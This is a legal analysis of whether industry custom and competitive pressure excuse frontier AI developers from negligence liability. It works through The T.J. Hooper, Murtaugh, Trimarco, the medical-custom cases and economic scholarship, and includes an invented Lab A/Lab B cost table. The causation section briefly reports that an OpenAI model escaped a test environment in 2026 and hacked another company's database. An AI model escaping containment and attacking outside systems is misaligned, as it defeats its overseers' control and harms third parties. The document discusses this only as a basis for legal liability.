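# Industry custom and competitive pressure as excuses under the standard of care

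## What the excuse says and the legal terms it uses

Negligence is the branch of law that makes people and firms pay for harm they cause through carelessness. In the United States and other common-law countries, judges developed it case by case, and it applies to a new technology from the start, even if no legislature has written rules for that technology. It therefore already applies to frontier developers, the companies that train or release AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Critics argue that these companies are building dangerous systems too fast and with too few safeguards. The companies and their defenders reply with an argument based on competition, parts of which developers have made in public.

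The excuse is that all the leading companies take these risks, and one that slowed down to take more care would lose customers, researchers and investors to the others. The dangerous systems would still arrive, perhaps a few months later, so nobody would be safer. Worse, the company that took the lead might be more reckless than the one that gave it up. On this argument, a developer that presses on is acting prudently.

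### Four claims in one excuse

The excuse combines four defences, each of which depends on different facts. The custom claim is that the developer did what the rest of its industry does, which can be checked against how other developers test and guard their models. The competitive-cost claim is that the developer would have lost its place in the market by taking more care, which depends on sales, hiring and investment. The inevitability claim is that the same harm would have happened without the developer's conduct, which depends on whether the victim would have been better off without it. The safer-builder claim is that holding back would have handed the field to a less careful rival and so raised total risk, which depends on how careful the rival is and how much of the field it would have taken.

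A developer can be right about one of these claims and wrong about another. If every company but one runs a certain safety test, and that company would have lost its largest contract by stopping to run it, its competitive-cost claim is true but its custom claim is false. The reverse is true if the test is inexpensive and nobody runs it. The inevitability and safer-builder claims conflict when applied to the same harm. If the harm would have happened in the same way whatever the developer did, the developer's restraint could not have made it more likely. A developer that wants to rely fully on both claims therefore has to apply them to different harms.

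In practice, the claims reinforce each other. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warn that under competitive pressure one company's irresponsible practices can weaken other companies' incentives to be careful. If that is right, the custom a developer cites may result partly from the competition the developer complains about.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

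A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue, and negligence is the most general one. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Products liability, a separate and partly stricter body of rules, may also apply. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. But products liability covers only harm from products that someone sells or distributes. Negligence also covers harm from a model that a company uses internally and that escapes, as happened in 2026 when an OpenAI model got out of a test environment and hacked another company's online database.

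Lists of what the plaintiff must prove differ. Goldberg and Zipursky (2001), in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*, found a four-element account in all but perhaps two American states, while the draft Restatement they were criticising had three elements and did not list duty separately. Restatements are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and courts often adopt their wording. Since October 2024 the institute has also been working on principles for harm caused by AI, which it intends to base on existing tort doctrine. A list of five elements (duty, breach, factual causation, scope of liability and damage) is the most useful here because it separates the points at which the four claims enter.

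*Thompson v. Kaczinski*, decided by the Supreme Court of Iowa in 2009, shows how the elements fit together. A couple had taken a trampoline apart and left the pieces unsecured in their yard, about 38 feet from a gravel road. A few weeks later, a thunderstorm blew the top onto the road, and a driver swerved to avoid it, lost control and rolled his car. The trial judge threw the case out before it reached a jury, holding that the couple owed the driver no duty because they could not have foreseen the accident. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling and sent the case back for trial.

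### Duty and breach

Duty concerns whether the defendant had to take care towards the plaintiff at all. The Iowa court adopted the rule in the Third Restatement, then still a draft, that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty of reasonable care. As Steenson (2023) notes, the Third Restatement moves foreseeability from duty to breach. So where courts follow it, a developer cannot usually end a case early by arguing that nobody could have predicted how its model would fail. The jury decides that issue unless no reasonable person could disagree about it. The plaintiff also does not need a contract with the developer. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, a company owes the duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

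Courts sometimes make exceptions, ruling for reasons of policy that a whole class of defendants owes no duty. Car dealers, for example, need not check that their customers have valid driving licences. A frontier developer might try to present the safer-builder claim as such a policy reason. But a no-duty ruling for frontier developers as a class would protect the reckless rival along with the careful company, and the claim depends on the difference between them.

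Breach means failing to take reasonable care, which is what a reasonably careful person or firm would do in the circumstances. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, stresses that this standard is based on how people should behave, whereas an older idea of ordinary care was based on how they usually behave. The standard is the same for everyone in similar circumstances. A hobbyist who builds models has to know the techniques a reasonably prudent builder would know, but neither hobbyists nor professionals have to use research that practitioners have not yet established.

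Other developers' practices are evidence of which precautions are feasible and which risks the trade knows about, but they seldom settle whether a developer took reasonable care. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported court decisions on technologies from railroads to digital platforms, counting industry custom as one form of standard. They found that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive and that non-compliance is rarely enough by itself to prove the plaintiff's case. The classic authority on custom is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision about tugboats.

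The competitive-cost claim also concerns breach. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), judges and juries consider the foreseeable risks, the severity of the potential harm and the burden of adequate safeguards. They do not require every possible precaution. A developer making this claim is asking the court to count a weaker market position as part of the burden of safeguards.

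So far, plaintiffs have made more use of competition than defendants have. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI's chief executive moved the launch of the model GPT-4o to May 13, 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by one day, and that this squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps. Ramakrishnan looked at how AI developers have replied to suits over dangerous model behaviour and found that in each case they said they had taken reasonable precautions. That answer denies breach directly, without relying on competitive pressure.

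The safer-builder claim is a third argument about breach. It is a justification, because the developer can admit that its model was risky but maintain that the risk was worth taking for the public's sake. Negligence law allows such arguments, since courts weigh the size of a risk against the social usefulness of the conduct that creates it. Ramakrishnan gives a similar example. Once many models can carry out cyberattacks, openly releasing one more might help defenders more than attackers, and he thinks a liability rule should take that benefit into account. Because the safer-builder claim concerns everybody's safety rather than the developer's own losses, a court could accept it and give no weight to the competitive-cost claim, or vice versa.

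Commentators disagree about whether negligence law can reach the decision to build or release a model. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness), argues that courts look only at whether the defendant should have taken some further precaution. If he is right, a developer that took every known precaution would not need the safer-builder claim, because no court would ask it to defend the release itself. Ramakrishnan disagrees, and good authority supports him. In *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 British case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, Lord Reid wrote that if people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there at all. American courts have likewise held that selling a drug can be negligent when the drug is too harmful for anyone to use. On this view, a developer may well have to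 justify releasing its model, and it could use the safer-builder claim to try to do so.

### Causation, scope and damage

A plaintiff who has proved breach must still pass the but-for test by showing that the harm would not have happened without the breach. Ramakrishnan points out that the careless part of the developer's conduct must have caused the injury, not just the conduct in general. If a developer skipped a round of safety testing and its model then gave someone dangerous advice, the plaintiff has to show that the testing would have led the developer to fix the model or hold it back. Judges often ease this burden when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

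A developer can make the inevitability claim here in two ways. It may argue that the missing safeguard would not have worked, or that the safeguard would have worked on its own model but the harm would have come through somebody else's. A hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues helps show how the second argument affects causation. A company releases a model without reasonable safeguards, and a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. In their example, the criminal could not have written the worm without that model, or with a properly guarded one, so causation is simple. If a rival had also released an equally capable and equally unguarded model, the developer could argue that the criminal would have used that one.

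A developer can make the same argument again when the court sets damages, because compensation is meant to put the victim in the position she would have been in without the wrong. A firm that carelessly burns down a house on Monday may argue that it owes little if a flood was certain to sweep the house away on Tuesday. But even if the inevitability argument succeeds on causation or damages, it doesn't show that the developer acted prudently, as the excuse was supposed to. The developer could avoid paying even if the court finds that it breached its duty of care.

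Scope of liability, which many lawyers still call proximate cause, limits which harms a careless defendant is liable for. Under the Third Restatement, the defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. The Supreme Court of Iowa borrowed the Restatement's example of a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. The hunter was careless because the child might have shot someone, so he is not liable for the broken toe. For AI, the hard cases involve criminals who misuse a model, and the developer's best argument is usually that it could not have foreseen the misuse. None of the four claims about rivals is naturally an argument about scope of liability.

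The damage element requires an actual injury, normally to a person's body or property. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a traffic ticket but is not liable in negligence. This matters for the excuse because developers talk about what might happen if they or their rivals went ahead, while a negligence suit for damages begins only after an injury has occurred. The jury then has to judge the developer's choice by the risk that was foreseeable when the developer made it.

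### Care and loyalty

The discussion so far concerns strangers. A developer must not carelessly injure them, but it does not otherwise have to serve their interests. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act for the benefit of particular people and owes them care in looking after their interests. It also owes them loyalty, which in Choi's account means putting their interests ahead of its own.

### Lab A and Lab B

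An invented case illustrates these arguments with numbers. Lab A and Lab B are competing frontier developers, and Lab A has a new model ready. It can release the model now or first add a safeguard that delays the release by three months. The danger is a harm that would cost $200 billion. Ramakrishnan uses a harm of the same size in an example about insolvency. His developer has $5 billion in assets and chooses among safety regimes costing $10 million, $50 million and $200 million, but it has no competitor.

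| | Lab A releases now | Lab A adds the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Lab A causes the harm this year | 1% | 0.4% |
| Cost of the safeguard | none | $300 million |
| Benefit that users lose through the delay | none | $100 million |
| Profit that moves from Lab A to Lab B | none | $1 billion |
| Chance that Lab B causes such a harm this year | 1% | 1% |

Lab A pays the $300 million itself. The people who would have used the model during those three months bear the $100 million loss. The $1 billion goes to Lab B instead of Lab A, and Lab B runs its 1% risk whatever Lab A does.

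## The rule in The T.J. Hooper and the weight of custom

The case most lawyers cite for the rule that custom alone does not excuse a defendant is *The T.J. Hooper*. Judge Learned Hand (1932) held a towing company liable for the loss of two coal barges because its tugs had no working radios, even though only one line on the coast supplied its tugs with them. Judges and scholars still disagree about how much he decided and whether he had the facts right.

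### The loss of the barges

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, at about midnight on March 8 in fair weather. The wind rose to a gale before noon the next day. The last barge in each tow got into trouble near Atlantic City, sixty or seventy miles further north. Both barges leaked, their pumps failed, and they sank after rescuers had taken off their crews.

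The coal owners sued the barge company, and the barge company sued the tugs. The trial judge found all four vessels unseaworthy. He held each tug and its lost barge jointly liable to the cargo owner, and he made each tug pay half the damages for the barge. On appeal, Hand agreed that the barges had been in poor condition. He did not fault the masters' handling of the tows once the storm broke, since turning back might have been worse than going on. The tugs' liability therefore depended on whether the masters should have put in at the Breakwater when they could see no reason in the sky to do so.

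They would have received one by radio. The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts at ten in the morning and ten in the evening. The morning report for March 8 predicted fair weather that night and increasing winds the next day, Friday. The evening report was worse, with east and southeast winds becoming "fresh to strong". Neither report predicted the actual winds, which blew at forty to fifty miles an hour for five hours or more and peaked at fifty-six.

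The master of another tow heading north that day learned the substance of the morning report at about noon. His barometer had dropped a little, and he put in at the Breakwater that afternoon. Three more tows followed him. Two of their masters testified that they had acted partly on his example, but they too had received the report or something like it. Hand was impressed by this evidence. Courts seldom have evidence of what impartial experts thought of a danger at the time, supported by how those experts acted.

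The master of the tug *Montrose* testified that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had received a report like the evening one. The master of the tug *Hooper* said he would have turned back, although Hand discounted this answer somewhat because the lawyer's question had called the report a "storm warning". Neither man had heard either forecast. Both had their own radio sets on board, which were "partly a toy" and did not work. The towing company had neither supplied nor checked the sets.

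### Hand's reasoning

Hand considered the forecasts before the radios. He concluded that a prudent master who had heard the evening report would have sheltered, because four masters had done so based on the milder morning report. He accepted that sound barges would probably have survived the gale, but he thought a master should not put his tow to every test that it would survive if fit.

He then asked what the masters would have needed in order to hear the report. A suitable receiver cost little and was reasonably reliable if maintained. Twice a day it brought in predictions that a crew could not get any other way. Tugs towing heavy barges needed it more than other vessels, because a tow strung out over half a mile can barely manoeuvre. Hand compared the receiver to the master's binoculars, saying it served as the tug's ears just as they served as its eyes. He put no figures on any of this,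 and his formula for weighing the burden of a precaution against the risk came fifteen years later.

He turned only then to the argument that the industry had not generally adopted radios. He admitted that courts, including his own, had sometimes seemed to treat a trade's general practice as the standard of care. In most cases, he wrote, reasonable prudence is common prudence. But common prudence is never the measure of reasonable prudence, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting available new devices. An industry may not set its own tests, "however persuasive be its usages". Courts must ultimately decide what the law requires, and some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

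People quote that broad statement, but Hand did not need it to decide the case. He went on to say that there was no custom at all about receivers, since some tugs had them and some did not. At most, the company could say that radios were not yet in general use. He wrote that when some people in a trade have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others too slack. He added that a statute requiring ships to carry transmitters had no bearing on the case, because a transmitter is for calling for help and a receiver is for getting news. He held the tugs liable because they would have heard the reports with working receivers.

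Retellings often omit the narrower ground. Hurwitz and Lu, for example, say the industry's custom was not to have radios, which makes the case a direct clash between a custom and a court. By Hand's account, there was no such clash. Dictum is a remark that goes beyond what a case requires, and later courts need not follow it. Hand's statement about a lagging calling is arguably dictum, although he cited two United States Supreme Court decisions to support it.

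The two grounds would apply to different developers. If some frontier developers use a safeguard and others do not, the narrower ground is enough, because a developer without the safeguard has no custom to rely on. If nobody uses it, the plaintiff needs the broad statement. She would also have to show that the safeguard was available, since Hand was writing about a device that anyone could buy cheaply. His opinion does not require an industry to invent new precautions.

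The narrower ground is in one respect the more demanding, because taken literally it would let the most cautious firm in an industry set the standard for everyone, however expensive or pointless its precautions. Hand had already found that a radio was cheap and useful when he said the tugs with radios were right, so that statement is better read together with the finding.

### The rule before and after 1932

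The rule predates Hand's opinion. Fifty-two years earlier, in *Mason v. The Steam-Tug William Murtaugh* (1880), District Judge Choate dealt with another tug, another coal barge and an argument much closer to the one that AI companies make. In November 1879 the tug took ten boats across the bay of New York in a wind of about 21 miles an hour. One of them, the *J. Stackpole*, carried some 225 tons of fine coal and had no hatch covers. She sank when water came in through the hatches.

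The tug's side pointed out that other tows had crossed safely that day, some of them with loaded boats that also had no hatch covers. Choate answered that if fifty steamships run at full speed through dense fog without an accident and the fifty-first hits another vessel, the safe passage of the fifty is no defence. The tug's side also argued that using open boats was the custom of the coal trade, that it saved the expense of trimming the cargo, and that liability would badly hurt the towing business. Choate replied that many practices at sea grow up partly from self-interest and partly because people suppose they must do what others do "in the competition for employment". He held that courts cannot approve such practices if they fall below the standard of care. An American court had therefore rejected the custom claim and a version of the competitive-cost claim together as early as 1880.

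The barge's owner recovered only half his loss because Choate found that his master had been negligent too. The master knew the bay well and had let the boat go out uncovered without objecting. The victim in this case had taken part in the custom, unlike people who have never dealt with an AI developer.

Hand gave much weight to the four tows that sheltered, while Choate gave almost none to the tows that crossed. These positions are consistent because the four masters had acted on information about a particular danger, so their decision showed what informed people thought of it. The safe crossings in 1879 showed mainly that an unsafe practice usually ends without an accident. A developer that points to years of releases without a catastrophe is offering the kind of evidence Choate discounted. If the feared event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the probability of ten years without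 it is about 90%, so a jury can learn very little from such a record.

The Supreme Court stated the rule in 1903, in *Texas and Pacific Railway v. Behymer*. A conductor had ordered a brakeman onto the icy roofs of some freight cars, and the brakeman fell when the train stopped with a jolt. Jolts were normal on freight trains, but Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought a jury could still find it careless to stop that way with men on top of the cars. He wrote that what people usually do may be evidence of what they ought to do, but that the law measures conduct against "reasonable prudence", which even a common practice can fail to meet.

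The plaintiff, rather than the defendant, relied on custom in *Trimarco v. Klein*, which New York's highest court decided in 1982 and Open Casebook's *Custom and Insurance* reprints. Vincent Trimarco was getting out of the bath in his rented apartment in July 1976 when its door, made of ordinary glass, shattered and cut him badly. His expert testified that shatterproof materials had been in common use for bathroom enclosures since at least the early 1950s. The landlords' own manager agreed that since at least 1965, landlords who had to install glass for these enclosures had customarily used plastic or safety glass. The jury assessed Trimarco's damages at $400,000 and took off 40% for his own carelessness, but an intermediate court dismissed the case because nobody had warned the landlords about this door.

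The high court held that the evidence of custom was enough to go to a jury. It reasoned that a common practice reflects the judgment and experience of many people, shows that a precaution is practical, and gives everyone else in the trade a chance to learn the safer way. The practice need not be universal, so long as it is well enough defined that someone in the business ought to know of it. But customs, the court said, "run the gamut of merit like everything else", so the jury must decide whether a custom is itself reasonable before relying on it. The court also approved the trial judge's instruction that one landlord's use of a safer practice does not establish a standard, which corrects the literal reading of Hand's narrower ground. Trimarco lost his award, and the court ordered a new trial, because the trial judge had wrongly let the jury hear about a safety-glass statute that did not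 cover old doors.

Under Section 13 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, complying with custom is evidence that the defendant was not negligent, and departing from custom in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence. In either case, the jury may still reach the opposite conclusion.

If compliance with custom were conclusive proof of reasonable care, an industry could lower its legal duties by agreeing, or merely drifting, into doing less, and a cost-saving habit like the open hatches would become lawful once enough firms adopted it. Treating departure from custom as conclusive proof of negligence would make a firm liable for replacing a customary precaution with a better one. Parchomovsky and Stein, in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that courts' reliance on custom already has some of this effect, because it taxes firms that innovate and subsidises firms that copy conventional technology.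 The Restatement's condition that the departure must increase risk removes part of the problem, but the innovator must still persuade a jury that a method nobody else uses is at least as safe.

A plaintiff who can show that the defendant did less than its competitors has an easy case to make, because the competitors have already proved that the precaution is feasible. A plaintiff who challenges the practice of the whole industry has to show from other evidence that the precaution would have worked and was worth its cost. Hurwitz and Lu sum up the courts' treatment of custom as "a floor of knowledge, not as a ceiling of obligation", meaning that a firm cannot plead ignorance of what its trade knows and may have to do more than its trade does.

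### When custom deserves weight

If custom is only evidence, a court needs a way to tell strong evidence from weak. The most developed answer comes from William Landes and Richard Posner, who founded much of the economic analysis of tort law. Hemel's *Tort Law as a Public Good* (2016) sets out their view in order to respond to it.

Landes and Posner's argument depends on whether the people at risk are the industry's customers. Suppose a radio costs a tug owner $7 a voyage and reduces the shipper's expected loss by $9. The owner can fit the radio and raise his price by $8, leaving both a dollar better off. An owner who refuses will lose business to one who agrees. If competition works as it should, the industry will adopt every precaution worth more than it costs, and no others, without help from a court. Custom then results from many bargains between people who paid for both the accidents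 and the precautions, and a judge has little reason to think she can do better. Landes and Posner therefore found it "impossible to understand" how a device that was cheap and useful to customers could fail to be customary.

None of this happens when the victims are strangers. A pedestrian doesn't negotiate with the maker of the car that hits him, and he can't take his business elsewhere. A precaution that protects only strangers raises a firm's costs and brings in no revenue, so competition tends to drive it out. Posner drew this distinction as a federal judge in *Rodi Yachts v. National Marine* in 1993. He called the rule that custom is no defence "obviously sound" where the industry has no actual or potential contract with the people it endangers. Where potential victims are customers, he thought the market fixes a standard of care and the main job of tort law is to hold firms to it. In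 his textbook, excerpted in course notes at Occidental College, he calls it ironic that Hand, of all judges, laid down the classic rule against custom in a case where the plaintiff was the defendant's customer. He also notes that courts have traditionally allowed a defence of custom in medical malpractice, where the victims are patients, which fits the theory.

The theory requires customers to know about the risk and to be able to tell a careful firm from a careless one. A barge owner hiring a tug might know whether it carried a radio, but he would find it harder to know whether the radio worked. The radios on the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* did not. When customers can see less of what a firm does, their acceptance of a practice is weaker evidence that it is safe.

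In the invented case of Lab A, the theory suggests that competition would push custom in the wrong direction. The safeguard costs Lab A's users $100 million in delay. The $200 billion harm, if it is something like an epidemic or a power grid failure, would fall mostly on people who are not Lab A's customers. Users would therefore reward whichever lab released first, and releasing without the safeguard could eventually become the custom. Under Landes and Posner's argument, a court should give that custom very little weight. Custom deserves more weight when a paying user complains that a model gave her bad advice, provided that she could have known what she was getting.

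### Epstein's criticism and the replies

The law professor Richard Epstein made the sharpest attack on Hand's opinion. His *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992) traced the theory and history of custom in tort law up to Hand's decision. According to Hemel, Epstein concluded that Hand had misread the facts and taken precedents out of context to produce "a populist manifesto for the tort law". In *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe*, a reply to another scholar's doubts about customary practice in copyright, Epstein wrote that he still defends custom in a wide range of tort and contract settings.

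His factual point comes from the trial record. Epstein and, separately, Landes and Posner reexamined it and found that at least 90% of East Coast tugs had radios at the time. The trial judge likewise described radio use on coastwise tugs as almost a universal practice, and he based the owner's duty to supply working sets on that practice. If so, the company lost because it fell below the custom of its trade, and Hand did not need to say that a whole trade might lag.

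Part of the disagreement is about what the custom was. Hand wrote that only one line equipped its tugs with radios and that the others relied on their crews. Nine out of ten tugs could still have had a radio if most of the sets belonged to crew members. It could therefore have been customary for tugs to carry radios but not for owners to supply them. The company's tugs did carry radios, but the sets did not work. Hand was concerned with whether owners supplied radios because he had to decide whether the owner, rather than the master, was responsible for the equipment. But his remark that "some had them, some did not" blurs the two practices, and on this point Epstein's complaint seems fair.

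The complaint concerns the reasoning, since the company loses either way. It also fits the economic theory rather well. Landes and Posner would expect a cheap device that protects customers to spread without a court's help, and radios had largely spread among tugs by 1928. The case is therefore a poor example of an industry lagging behind. But that does little to help a defendant who wants custom to be conclusive, because *Murtaugh* and *Behymer* had rejected that rule long before Hand wrote.

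Landes and Posner also observed that later courts citing *The T.J. Hooper* have generally not followed Hand's outright rejection of the custom defence. This is true if Hand's "never" is read to mean that custom is irrelevant, but he did not mean that. He called an industry's usages persuasive, and he relied on the conduct of other masters to decide what prudence required. Treating custom as evidence, as the court did in *Trimarco*, is consistent with what he wrote.

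In his own reply, Hemel accepts most of the economists' assumptions but still sides with Hand. The market argument depends on firms and customers knowing which precautions are worth having. Finding out costs money, and once one firm has the answer, its competitors can copy it for free. Hemel uses a small model to show why everyone might rationally stay ignorant. A tug without a radio faces an expected loss of 10. A radio costs 7 and is equally likely to reduce that loss to 1 or to 9. A study costing 2 would reveal which.

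| What a single tug owner can do | Study | Radio | Expected accidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the radio without a study | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Pay for the study and fit the radio only if it works well | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 11 |

Doing nothing is the cheapest choice for each owner, so nobody commissions the study and nobody fits a radio. This is a bad result for an industry with 100 tugs. The study costs 2 and has an even chance of saving each owner 2, an average of 1 per tug, so it is worth 100 to the industry. A shipper suing for a lost cargo, barge and tug worth 1,000 would pay for the study, because it has an even chance of supporting her case. The whole industry then learns from the judgment whether radios are worth having, which a court that deferred to custom would never find out.

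Hemel qualifies this argument. Most cases settle, many verdicts provide no information about the precaution, and judges and juries make mistakes. He also concedes that tug radios are a strained example because their benefits obviously exceeded their cost. His better examples are cases like *Estate of Spinosa v. International Harvester*, in which nobody could tell by intuition whether a pickup truck should have had a second braking system. He also thinks deference to custom may be safer in an industry with few firms, since a large firm keeps more of the benefit of its own research.

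That last exception covers industries with few firms, such as frontier AI, but it assumes that the benefit of the research goes to the firm or to customers who will pay for it. Even a dominant developer has little commercial reason to find out how well a safeguard protects strangers. Landes and Posner already accept that customs that protect strangers may be too lax because nobody pays for the precaution. Hemel's argument adds that these customs may also be too lax because nobody has paid for research into whether the precaution works.

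### How lay people judge what is reasonable

In an ordinary negligence suit, unlike an admiralty case such as *The T.J. Hooper*, a jury usually decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. The judge will tell the jurors that custom is evidence but does not settle the question. In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018), Kevin Tobia, a legal scholar and philosopher, tested whether people can separate what is usual from what is right.

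Tobia studied quantities that the law requires to be reasonable, such as the delay before a criminal trial, the time allowed for accepting a contract offer, a lawyer's fee and the interest on a loan. He asked some participants what the average quantity was, others what the ideal would be, and others what was reasonable. For many of these quantities, the figure people called reasonable fell between the average and the ideal. The average and the ideal together predicted what people judged reasonable better than either did alone.

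Tobia concludes that reasonableness is a hybrid idea, partly about what people do and partly about what they should do. He thinks the law should embrace this rather than correct it. The influence of the ideal works against a defendant who hopes that common practice will be enough. But the average also influenced participants' judgments, although nobody had told them to treat it as a standard.

This suggests that evidence of lax practice across an industry would lower what jurors demand, even if they follow the judge's instructions and reject custom as a complete defence. The experiments don't test that directly. The participants were estimating quantities, most of them with no injured person to consider, and they supplied their own idea of the average instead of hearing experts argue about one. A juror who learns that every company skipped a test, and that someone died as a result, might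 react against the whole industry.

Solomon (2014), in *Juries, Social Norms, and Civil Justice*, draws on social and cognitive psychology to question whether juries are well suited to identifying and applying social norms. He proposes that courts adopt presumptive rules on breach that defer to outside signs of those norms, including statutes, regulations, custom and the market. Such presumptions would make verdicts easier to predict and would help defendants more than the present rule does. But if a custom were flawed, the trial would start from a flawed standard. That may be acceptable for a practice that customers understand and pay for. Where strangers bear the risk, however, the plaintiff would have to overcome a presumption based on the decisions of firms that had little commercial reason to protect her.

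## Whether frontier AI has a custom that courts would respect

Medicine is the main exception to the rule that custom is only evidence of reasonable care. Courts have traditionally judged doctors against other doctors, so a doctor who followed accepted practice usually won a malpractice suit even if the jurors would have preferred something safer. If courts treated frontier developers the same way, following industry custom would be a nearly complete defence. To get that treatment, a developer would have to persuade a court that building AI models resembles medicine in the relevant ways, and show that the industry has an accepted practice.

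### The medical exception

The English version of the exception comes from *Bolam v. Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). The hospital gave John Bolam electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant and with little physical restraint, and he suffered fractures around his hips during the treatment. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors in his field accepts as proper, even if other doctors reject it. The jury found for the hospital. Because the practice need not be the majority's, the test can protect doctors on both sides of a professional disagreement.

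The House of Lords limited courts' deference to expert opinion in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy suffered brain damage after his breathing failed in hospital and a doctor did not come. The hospital admitted that she should have come but argued that, even if she had, she would not have put a tube in his airway, and that a responsible doctor could have made the same choice. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a judge may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, for instance because the experts never weighed the risks against the benefits. He expected judges to do this rarely, and the family lost.

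An American court went much further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling lost much of her sight to glaucoma, which her ophthalmologists did not test for until she was 32. Their profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The Supreme Court of Washington held the doctors negligent anyway because the test was cheap and harmless. It relied on Holmes in *Behymer* and Hand in *The T.J. Hooper*. Few courts have followed the decision, and Washington's legislature passed a statute the next year to restore the professional standard. The decision is open to criticism because the judges counted the price of one test but did not consider the false alarms that 25,000 tests would produce.

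In *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court stopped applying the *Bolam* test to what doctors tell patients about risks. Doctors must now tell patients about the risks a reasonable patient would want to know about, whatever other doctors usually disclose. Medical training helps a doctor estimate a risk, but it does not entitle her to decide how much risk someone else should accept.

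The American Law Institute weakened the exception in the United States in May 2024, when it approved a restatement of medical malpractice law. The restatement defines reasonable medical care as the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers regard as competent. Customary practice is still strong evidence of competence, but a patient can argue that a common practice has fallen behind what competent doctors now know. Each state's courts will decide whether to adopt this wording. A developer that asked courts to treat it like a doctor would therefore be relying on an exception that is getting weaker.

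### Whether the reasons for deference apply to AI developers

Courts have had several reasons for trusting doctors, and licensing is the easiest one to check. Hurwitz and Lu observe that the professional standard mostly applies to members of self-regulating professions. Even when a court defers to the medical profession, a licensing board can still take away a bad doctor's licence. AI engineers don't need a licence, so no board can stop a careless one from working. Choi doubts that a licence is essential to professional status, and he has argued that courts deferred to doctors long before medicine became a profession in the modern sense. That history suggests courts did not always insist on licensing, but AI engineers still lack the disciplinary system that makes deference to doctors safer today.

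Courts also defer to medical custom because surgeons share training, and jurors who cannot judge an operation unaided rely on what surgeons have learned. AI developers share much knowledge too, since, as Choi points out, they form a small community and the most capable models use a narrow set of designs. But they agree much more about how to build a capable model than about how to make one safe. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), acknowledges that there is no consensus on reliable ways to measure the risks. Technical difficulty also hasn't led courts to defer to the makers of trucks or forklifts. In suits against them, experts explain the engineering and the jury still decides.

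Medical custom also rests on experience. Doctors have treated the same conditions many times and seen the results, although *Helling* shows that a profession can still settle on a questionable habit. Hurwitz and Lu argue that custom owes much of its value to this collective learning, and that a new industry has had little time for it. Frontier developers have plenty of experience with some harms, such as bad advice to users, because they can study very large numbers of conversations. They have almost no experience with catastrophes, and each new model may have abilities that earlier ones lacked. A court could reasonably give some weight to their practice on familiar harms but very little to their practice on catastrophes.

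Finally, a doctor must act in the patient's interests, and a medical profession that sets its own standard is weighing the risks and benefits of treatment for the same person. A developer that releases a model imposes some of the risk on strangers who receive little of the benefit and have not agreed to the risk. Its choice about how much risk they should bear is also closer to the decision in *Montgomery* than to a surgeon's choice of technique.

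### Choi's argument for a professional standard

Choi makes the best case for treating AI developers like doctors. He thinks the customary standard arguably suits them better than ordinary reasonableness, because practices are changing quickly and differ between applications, so a jury would struggle to identify a single reasonable way of working. Where a profession has several schools of thought, the customary standard protects someone who follows a minority school. Developers could therefore try different approaches without a court settling on one too early. He adds that they would still face some scrutiny, because experts would have to testify about what the industry does and some practices are so bad that no expert is needed to condemn them.

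He worked out the theory in a law review article, *AI Malpractice*, which Rebecca Crootof reviewed for Jotwell in 2024. In his view, courts gave doctors their own standard because juries cannot be trusted to judge fairly when things go badly wrong despite good work. He looks for three conditions:

- The work involves substantial uncertainty and so requires discretion.
- Some serious harm is statistically unavoidable, even when the work is competent.
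- The people doing the work provide an essential service.

He finds that AI development meets the first two conditions. Training a model depends partly on judgement and on habits learned by trial and error, and even a competent developer's model will sometimes cause harm. AI development did not meet the third condition in 2024, so he favoured strict liability until AI became an ordinary part of life, when he would have courts choose a negligence standard. A developer could now argue that this has happened.

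Crootof agrees with him about strict liability for the near term but sees problems with the test. "Substantial", "serious" and "essential" are vague. Juries apply most of negligence law's many vague terms afresh in each case, but a judge chooses the standard of care, and that choice can bind later courts long after the technology has changed. Crootof also doubts that one standard has to cover everything a developer does, since courts judge even medical workers by ordinary care for some mistakes, such as filling a prescription with the wrong drug.

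Her example is OpenAI, which had published its own list of the harms its model might cause. A jury applying the ordinary standard could find the company's precautions against those foreseeable harms inadequate. Under a professional standard, OpenAI could credibly reply that it did far more than most similar companies, and it would win even if all of them did too little.

The condition about unavoidable harm seems to me the weakest part of the analogy.

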